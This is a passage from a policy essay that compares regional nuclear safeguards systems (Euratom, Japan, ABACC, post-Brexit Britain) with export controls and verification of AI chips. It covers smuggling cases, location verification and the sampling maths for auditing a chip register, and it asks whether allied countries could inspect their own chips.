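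Keikichi Masuhara, a member of the Japanese parliament, raised a similar doubt shortly before ratification. Citing an engineering professor, he questioned whether a national authority could inspect its own country's plants alongside the IAEA. In practice it could, but the IAEA's evidence would have to carry more weight than in Euratom, because no inspectors from neighbouring countries would take part.

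The IAEA has since built a large presence in Japan. It opened an office in Tokyo in 1984 and has shared a laboratory with the government at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant since 2005. Japan accepted the Additional Protocol in 1999. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which now runs the national system, the Agency used its right of access under that protocol 25 times in 2025.

National inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on inspections that year, 717 of them at reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Material Control Centre supplied 1,810 of those days and government officials the other 144. The Authority concluded that operators had properly accounted for all the nuclear material in Japan, including about 213 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in spent fuel. Few countries measure their material so thoroughly, but the finding reassures foreign governments mainly because the IAEA can check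 it.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Thirty-three years after Cole warned of a "Latinatom", one was created with two members, Argentina and Brazil. The two were regional rivals, and each had secretly developed a way to enrich uranium. Neither had joined the NPT, which both considered discriminatory. In the 1980s, as civilian governments replaced military rule, the two countries' leaders and technical staff began visiting each other's nuclear sites.

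A chronology in Nuclear Engineering International shows that Argentina and Brazil then moved quickly. In November 1990 their presidents announced a common system of nuclear accounts, mutual inspections and joint talks with the IAEA. On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty that banned any nuclear explosive device and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The treaty came into force on 12 December, and the next day both governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement on IAEA safeguards.

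ABACC is based in Rio de Janeiro. It designates the inspectors, sends them and evaluates their findings, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Brazilians inspect plants in Argentina, and Argentines inspect plants in Brazil. An Argentine inspecting a Brazilian enrichment plant comes from the country with the most to fear from a Brazilian bomb, and he probably knows the technology from similar work at home. If Brazil wanted to hide uranium, it would have to deceive him or obtain his government's help.

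Euratom's inspectors had a weaker motive to suspect their hosts because they worked for an institution whose members were trying to build a common industry. When Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC, each needed to know whether the other was cheating. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who work for ABACC, attribute its creation to confidence-building between the two countries.

Mutual inspection has its own weaknesses. A government that demands wider access in the other country may face a similar demand at home, so both may prefer not to press. The system has only two members, so there is no neutral neighbour to settle a dispute over missing material. If the two governments agreed to hide something from the rest of the world, exchanging inspectors would not stop them.

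The four-party agreement addresses this last problem by adding the IAEA. The agreement came into force in 1994 and covers all the nuclear material in both countries' peaceful activities. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes joint inspections in which the IAEA works alongside ABACC personnel from both countries. ABACC and the IAEA can share the work, but the IAEA has to reach its own conclusions.

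ABACC began inspecting about two years before that agreement took effect, so for a short time it was a genuine self-inspection system for the plants that had been outside IAEA inspection. Its creation then brought in IAEA inspectors, whereas Cole had expected regional bodies to keep them out. ABACC has carried out more than 2,500 inspections since the early 1990s. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the four-party agreement now also meets their obligations under it.

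#### A substitute for the Additional Protocol

Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted the Additional Protocol. Brazil holds that countries should be free to decide whether to conclude one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2018). This became a problem when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agree on common rules, tightened its terms for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Many members wanted to require the Additional Protocol from every buyer.

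In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring buyers of the most sensitive nuclear exports to have an Additional Protocol in force, but it allowed an alternative. Until a buyer has a protocol in force, it can qualify by applying IAEA safeguards together with a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved. The negotiators wrote this alternative with ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency, in mind, although the rule does not name it. A supplier can still refuse to sell to a buyer that qualifies.

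ABACC is strongest at checking declared material, while the Additional Protocol helps the IAEA find plants that a government has not declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that ordinary IAEA safeguards had repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but he knew of no major failure where an Additional Protocol was also in force. An Argentine engineer might hear of a secret Brazilian plant through professional contacts, but this is much less dependable than a legal right of access for the IAEA.

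Bargaining power explains the exception better than any finding that ABACC was equally effective. The Group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil are both members, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it. They had created ABACC to reassure each other and could later use it to resist a demand from outsiders. This use of ABACC comes closer to what Cole feared than anything in its first years, although the exception's wording treats the alternative as temporary.

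#### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine with conventional weapons. The 1991 treaty preserved Argentina's and Brazil's right to nuclear propulsion, and the four-party agreement allows special procedures for nuclear material used for that purpose. Brazil has been discussing with the IAEA since 2022 what those procedures should be.

Brazil's navy wants to keep the design of its submarine reactor and fuel secret, and nobody can inspect a submarine on patrol. The IAEA needs enough information to be confident that the fuel has not gone into a weapon. Inspectors might weigh and seal the fuel before it goes aboard, then confirm its return and account for it again. For the several years in between, they would have to rely on seals, the submarine's movements and Brazil's assurances.

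Euratom's non-nuclear members have a similar right to withdraw material for propulsion, but none has built a nuclear submarine. Brazil's talks will therefore help decide what that right means in practice. They also matter to Argentina, whose inspectors could lose track of material they now follow. If Brazil lets ABACC monitor the fuel closely, Argentina will find the arrangement easier to accept, but other governments will still judge it mainly by what the IAEA can see.

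### Britain leaves the regional system

Britain moved in the opposite direction, from a regional inspectorate to a national one. In March 2017 it gave notice that it was leaving both the European Union and Euratom. The lawyer Silke Goldberg, whom Sudakovova cites, considered leaving Euratom a political decision rather than a legal necessity and attributed it to the government's reluctance to accept the authority of a non-British institution.

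By leaving Euratom, Britain gave up an inspectorate that was independent of the British government and could sanction companies and go to the European court. Britain also lost the agreements that depended on its membership. Its arrangement with the IAEA included Euratom as a third party, and its nuclear trade with the United States relied on the 1995 US–Euratom agreement.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated safety at nuclear sites, took over the inspections. It had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors and introduce a computer system to track nuclear material. Under the draft withdrawal agreement, Britain would also take over Euratom's safeguards equipment in British plants and reimburse the European Union for it. Euratom members share these expenses, but Britain had to build and maintain a full system on its own.

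The draft also required Britain, which was leaving Euratom, to provide safeguards of "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's. The Soviet Union had rejected Euratom's own claim to equivalence in the 1960s.

Britain signed new agreements with the United States and the IAEA in 2018. It also had to change agreements with other suppliers. For example, a protocol published by the UK government (2023) removed a reference to the old three-party arrangement from Britain's nuclear agreement with Japan.

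Coverage does not appear to have lapsed. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules applied until the end of that year, when the national system and the new American and IAEA agreements took over. The original plan called for the national system to be ready by March 2019, so the political delays gave the regulator twenty-one more months. An exit in 2019 without a transition would have been a much harder test of the new system.

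Britain's legal arrangements continued, but its safeguards inspections became less independent. A British regulator is now the only safeguards inspectorate at plants that the government has not opened to the IAEA. Euratom issued a warning to Sellafield's operator in 2006, but any similar warning would now have to come from a British authority to a company that the British government owns. The regulator may well be strict, but a foreign government that distrusted Britain would have less evidence than before.

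Few of Britain's suppliers distrust it. As in the 1950s, a country that already has nuclear weapons has little reason to divert imported fuel. Britain's allies can therefore accept a national inspectorate, but the same reasoning would not apply to a country suspected of wanting its first weapon.

### Was Cole right about the precedent?

| | Who inspects | Who checks the inspectors | Who most needs reassurance |
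|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom, 1958 | A staff drawn from the members | American officials, mainly through consultation | A friendly supplier |
| Euratom since 1977 | A staff drawn from the members | The IAEA, except at many French plants | Other NPT members, including rivals |
| Japan | National inspectors | The IAEA | Other NPT members and suppliers |
| Argentina and Brazil | Inspectors from the other country | The IAEA | Each other, then suppliers |
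| Britain since 2021 | National inspectors | The IAEA, at selected plants | Allied suppliers |

Cole was right that other countries would use Euratom's terms in their own negotiations. Japan did so openly and succeeded. He was wrong about the number of regional inspectorates that would follow, since ABACC is the only other one that regularly inspects nuclear plants in more than one country. He also did not foresee that a single country could obtain similar treatment without forming a group.

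The NPT explains much of this. Once it was in force, a new regional body could reduce the IAEA's work but no longer replace it, so a government would have gained far less by forming one than Euratom had gained in 1958. The Agency's standard agreement also included concessions open to every country, which removed another reason to copy Euratom.

The United States had ruled out self-inspection for its other customers even earlier, when it moved them to IAEA inspection in the 1960s. It could refuse them Euratom's terms because it controlled their fuel supply and most of them had no other supplier ready to offer better terms.

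Most regions also had little for a joint inspectorate to do. Many countries had no reactors, and since 1971 the IAEA has let countries with little or no nuclear material suspend most safeguards procedures. A regional system makes more sense where several neighbours have substantial nuclear industries and trade material with each other, as in Western Europe.

Neighbours that did have something to inspect often did not trust each other enough to begin. North and South Korea agreed on mutual inspections in a declaration that took effect in 1992, but they could not agree on how to conduct them, and none took place. Argentina and Brazil distrusted each other enough to want inspections, but they could let each other's inspectors in only because that distrust was already declining. They had spent years improving relations by then, and neither believed that the other was about to build a bomb.

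## How the United States and its allies check AI chips today

The countries that might one day inspect each other's AI chips already depend on each other to make them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out the many parallel calculations that AI models require. Several allied countries help produce each chip, and none controls the whole process from design to data centre.

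| Step | Leading companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Super Micro | Taiwan, United States |

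Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates most leading AI chips from its customers' designs. A packaging plant mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory, and an assembler typically puts eight finished GPUs in a server. A few large companies hold all the chips until this point. Diversion becomes much easier once the servers leave for data centres around the world, sometimes through resellers the chipmaker hardly knows.

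### National licences and American rules abroad

Each government licenses exports under its own law. The United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell extreme-ultraviolet machines there, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older machines too. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list that year. South Korea and Taiwan also license strategic goods, and in 2025 Taiwan began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, two major Chinese chip companies.

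Allied governments also prosecute offenders. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

American export controls reach further abroad than those of US allies. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a customer in Malaysia. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to more foreign-made items and tightened those on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce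 Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The department exempted tools shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls, but not those shipped from South Korea or Taiwan. An ally could therefore keep control of its own licensing if its policy was close enough to Washington's.

Congress may narrow that freedom. Under the Match Act, the United States would press allies to restrict both sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment in China (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). American officials would negotiate with key allies for a period and then impose the controls directly on foreign companies (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Lawmakers have softened one provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines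 instead of facing an outright ban. On 3 December 2026 the bill received the final approval needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### Checking where the chips went

A licence depends on what the exporter says about the buyer. American officials test these statements through end-use checks, visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are still there and being used as declared. In the mid-2020s the Commerce Department had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad to cover every kind of controlled American product. They have no police powers in the countries they visit, so they generally need the host government's cooperation.

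Companies therefore do much of the checking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set procedures for chip factories and packaging firms. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from a trusted designer or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. For example, a trusted packager can confirm that the chip falls below the limits.

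A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is the combined power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

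The exporter must also find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, American officials will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Exporters therefore have a strong reason to ask, but most of what they learn will come from the data centre itself.

Part of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. It had also supported a bill, which has not become law, to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports all of the rule.

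#### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reported. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial had not begun by December. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

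According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. At eight GPUs a server, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China and that the people checking saw non-working dummy units.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. The indictment describes a recording, dated December 18, the day before the inspection, of a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun and others preparing for it by using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun also answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. He pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026.

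If the allegations are true, the physical inventory failed because the compliance team counted the boxes accurately but did not test what was inside them. Switching on a random sample of servers and reading the chips' identity codes would probably have exposed the dummies. The buyer's side also knew when the government inspectors were coming and had time to prepare.

### Location verification

Location verification tests a working chip, so an empty server cannot pass. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

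maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives the signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending its request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true limit is probably nearer 400 kilometres. The southern Chinese city of Sanya is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Sanya or anywhere further north in China. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the limit set by each one.

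A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route could easily add 10 milliseconds to the reply of a chip that has never left Singapore. The method can confirm that a chip is close to an approved site, but when it fails to, somebody has to investigate. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so his best hope is to extract the secret key and put it in a computer near the approved site. The method therefore depends on how well the hardware protects the key. He can also leave the chip disconnected, in which case the missing reply is the only warning.

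Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that collects operating data and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The tool can confirm cryptographically that chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, are genuine. It also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that confirmation. It uses the servers' data and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

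On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery and to help verify chips during American government audits. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers that fail to comply, and Nvidia gave no deadline. Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer senators' questions about the company's export compliance.

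The Chip Security Act, another part of the defence bill, would make some form of checking compulsory, but not necessarily location verification. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. The act would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

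The Commerce Department would choose among them. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this is too slow and that the "periodic" audits the bill allows need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case is a good argument for unannounced visits.

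The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for recent chips in data centres whose owners cooperate.

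### Which countries Washington trusts

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, although approved companies could exceed it. The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland and Luxembourg, in the middle one, whereas the US–Euratom agreement treats all EU members alike.

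The tiers never took practical effect. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, when it introduced the controls on remote access. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

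The United States still grades countries, but through several separate lists. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say a dealer named Greg Lui exported servers from the United States using false papers that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where shipments needed no licence at the time.

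In these five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports to the Commerce Department. For other buyers, officials will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. That gives these governments a reason to improve their checks. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

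The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for transactions that involve only approved companies. A separate list determines where chip designers must be based to qualify as "authorized", a status that makes it easier for factories to ship their chips. The list includes Taiwan and certain mostly allied countries but not Israel, whose designers need individual approval.

The United States has also become less willing to give allied companies open-ended permission. From 2023, Samsung and SK Hynix could bring American tools into their memory factories in China without a separate licence for each shipment, and TSMC had similar permission for its factory in Nanjing. This "validated end-user" status required companies to keep records and admit American officials for reviews. The Commerce Department withdrew it from all three at the end of 2025 and gave them licences for 2026 instead.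 The factories kept running, but the companies must now reapply each year.

### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a club of trusted chip countries is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. According to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union were among those that joined in 2026.

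On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Taiwan, home of TSMC, was not among them, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, had yet to sign.

The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), supports cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government remains in charge of its own. The partners plan a joint list of technologies to protect and have proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration creates no inspectorate and gives no member the right to enter another's factories or data centres.

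Membership does not guarantee American trust either. The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on the day of the signing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule imposed new licence requirements on chips sent to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both of which signed the declaration on protecting chips together.

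An older group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates lists of sensitive exports among more than forty countries, but it has no inspectors either, and Russia is a member. No allied body inspects its members' AI chips. If American, Dutch and Japanese officials wanted to jointly count the servers in a Malaysian data centre, they would have to make a special arrangement with Malaysia.

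## Whether chip-producing allies could inspect themselves

Suppose the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea set up a joint inspectorate for AI chips. Together, these countries design the chips, make them and equip the factories. Washington would have to decide whether to rely on the inspectorate's checks instead of its own, as it did with Euratom in 1958. If a treaty ever limited AI development, Beijing would have to decide whether to let the inspectorate verify its own members' compliance. West Germany and Italy wanted the Soviet Union to accept a similar arrangement in the 1960s.

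Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI based on Euratom. The IAEA is the most frequently cited model, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The comparison with Euratom is therefore an inference from nuclear history, and experts on AI verification have not yet debated it.

### What Washington would need

Washington has a practical reason to accept help from allied inspectors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, has a small budget and outdated technology. They doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out alongside the government. Allied inspectors could also help make up the shortfall and, unlike a company's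 auditors, could have legal powers in their own countries. The State Department made a similar case for Euratom in 1960, when it said the United States was not policing its bilateral safeguards adequately.

The main lessons of the Euratom record for this decision concern candour and remedies. An ally's inspectorate is unlikely to help smuggle chips to a rival, but it might approve a sale it should have stopped and then keep quiet, as happened after the uranium vanished in 1968. A chip agreement would therefore need an express duty to report losses promptly, which the 1958 agreement lacked. It would also need remedies against a single company or member, because the United States has never been able to suspend its arrangements with one Euratom country alone. Washington would have to ask for these terms at the start. After 1978 it spent seventeen years seeking a right over reprocessing that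 it had not obtained in 1958, and the right it finally got is very hard to use.

The United States has a weaker political motive for accepting self-inspection now than it did in 1958. Dulles gave up American inspection partly to help build a united Europe. Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, has no comparable purpose, and Congress is considering imposing American controls directly on allied companies.

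The allies are still sensitive about their status. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that the European Union decided to join the pact two weeks after presenting plans to depend less on foreign technology, including American technology. According to the article's full headline, France called the pact colonisation. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reported that three EU members had already joined separately. European governments might well prefer a Japanese inspector to an American one, but Washington has less reason than in 1958 to give up its inspection rights to please them.

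### What Beijing would need

The Soviet Union never accepted Euratom's inspections alone, and the 1973 agreement let the IAEA make its own measurements in West German plants. If the chip-producing allies offered China only their own inspectors' reports, they would be offering the same kind of assurance that the Soviet Union rejected.

China would have more reason to reject the allies' self-inspection than the Soviet Union had to reject Euratom's. The allied governments already work together to keep advanced chips out of China. The Soviet Union was mainly worried about West Germany, and the NPT did not limit the American nuclear arsenal. But an AI treaty would have to limit the United States, the strongest of the allies and the one China would most want to inspect.

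In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt the most dangerous AI development. They expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips, so they do not think voluntary declarations would provide enough assurance.

Argentina and Brazil's inspections of each other are the closest nuclear precedent for a treaty between rivals. A Chinese inspector in a Texas data centre would have an obvious motive to search thoroughly, as would an American inspector in Inner Mongolia. But Argentina and Brazil admitted each other's inspectors only after years of improving relations.

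In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) gives three reasons why China might stay out of an international AI agency: its general antagonism with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency might satisfy the United States, but China would have to rely on inspectors it had no influence over.

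### The 1958 design in chip terms

Euratom's inspectors could enter a plant because a treaty gave them the right and a court could enforce it within days. A chip inspectorate would need similar rights in each member's law, so that a Dutch inspector could enter a packaging plant in Taiwan or a data centre in Virginia. Many chips also go to countries outside the bloc, where buyers would have to accept inspection as a condition of sale and governments would have to admit the inspectors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns against verification systems that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". Malaysia, for example, could reasonably object to inspectors from a body in which it had no vote.

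The inspectors would also need common records of each chip's path from the factory to the data centre. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity number and recording each transfer in a register. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible for it. That rule would give a large company a strong reason to check its customers, but it would not have deterred Asmara, the small German firm that bought the missing uranium in 1968 and had little to lose.

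The 1958 agreement required operators to deposit nuclear material they were not using in stores under Euratom's supervision. A similar rule would be useful for chips in warehouses. Location verification works only when a chip is installed and connected, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so it would not detect the diversion of chips in transit or storage. The inspectorate could seal idle chips in a supervised store and compare its contents with the register.

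Inspectors should find it easier to count chips independently than to measure uranium at a fuel factory. Chips come in whole numbers, so inspectors don't have to allow for material stuck in pipes or uncertain weights. But they do have to be sure that each chip is real. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first check serial numbers and then confirm a chip's identity cryptographically while it is switched on.

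Under one proposal, the inspecting authority could avoid some visits by picking a serial number at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A joint inspectorate could use its own offices. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time.

A dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and sell them, so inspectors would also have to check any chips reported broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a bloc with one million chips would replace 4,500 a year.

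The 1958 agreement provided for visits and consultations by American officials, but it did not set how many there would be or let the officials choose which plant to visit. Outsiders checking a chip inspectorate would need a guaranteed number of visits at short notice and the right to choose which chips to check.

They could also make future supplies depend on the inspectorate's performance. Belfield argues that this threat would work because AI companies cannot stockpile advanced chips for long before newer ones overtake them. Like the American fuel already in Europe in 1978, though, delivered chips would remain usable after an embargo.

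### Auditing a register of one million chips

Suppose the bloc's register lists one million chips, and an outside body checks it by choosing entries at random and asking to see each chip. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks find at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the same 300 checks will probably miss the problem:

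1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

The auditor would need about 3,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95 per cent.

| Chips missing from one million | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 16 | 0.5% | About 170,000 |

The last row matters because Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Random checks could reveal smuggling on the scale of a large data centre but could not enforce a limit that low. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) similarly concludes that random audits work well against widespread cheating but badly against a few false items.

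These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every dummy chip he inspects. If he misses half of them, his chance of detecting the 1 per cent loss falls from 95 to about 78 per cent.

The auditor also has to draw his sample from the whole register. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres, and one of these has sold all its chips. An auditor who picks 300 chips at random from the register will have to visit about 95 of the sites, so he will probably reach the empty one. If he saves on travel by picking three sites at random and checking 100 chips at each, he has only a 3 per cent chance of visiting it. Requests to send in randomly chosen chips would avoid much of this travel.

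A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, because the register may be out of date. If nobody recorded replacements for a year, about 0.45 per cent of the entries would be wrong even if every owner were honest. An auditor making 300 checks would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The auditor would have to ask for repair records and check more chips before accusing anyone, much as a nuclear inspector investigates a small difference in a material balance.

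#### When chips never enter the register

The audit cannot detect chips that are missing from the register. If factories made 1.1 million chips but recorded only one million, the auditor could check every entry and find every chip listed, yet learn nothing about the other 100,000.

To find unregistered processors, an inspector has to compare the register with the factories' inputs. Suppose each processor needs eight stacks of memory, and memory makers delivered 8.8 million stacks to the packaging plants, which used them all. The one million registered processors account for eight million stacks. The remaining 800,000 are enough for 100,000 more processors.

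A multinational bloc would be well placed to make this comparison, because a chip may use memory from South Korea and be packaged in Taiwan. A company that hid chips would need its foreign suppliers to falsify their records too. That should reassure the other members, but an outsider such as China might suspect the whole bloc of keeping false accounts and would want its own inspectors, or those of a body it trusted, to count what left the factories.

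*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production in some way, but only three call for inspections of chip factories.

A bloc that began today would also have to find the chips it has already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings housing only about three million of the 20.2 million, or 15 per cent, although it had looked only for large facilities.

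*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests starting with a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. Satellites could help find undeclared sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable only for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site with 1 per cent of the million chips in the example would be at about that limit.

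In 1958, Washington could accept a Euratom inspectorate that did not yet exist because the large reactors had not been built either. A chip inspectorate, by contrast, would start with millions of chips already in use and poor information about where many of them are.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

#### The allies are suppliers

Euratom's members received uranium from an outside supplier that could stop deliveries. In a chip bloc, the inspected countries would supply each other. This would give them more ways to enforce the rules, since the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory. But stopping supplies to TSMC would hurt every member, so the threat would be hard to believe. A fine or a temporary administrator, like the one Euratom imposed on a German fuel company in 1990, would be a more credible sanction.

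The members would also share an interest in selling chips, which could make their inspections less strict. In 1968 a Belgian company with unsold uranium accepted a doubtful buyer, and Euratom approved the contract. To reduce that risk, the bloc could keep its inspectors separate from the officials who promote exports and let the inspectors report losses without asking those officials first.

#### No worldwide body exists

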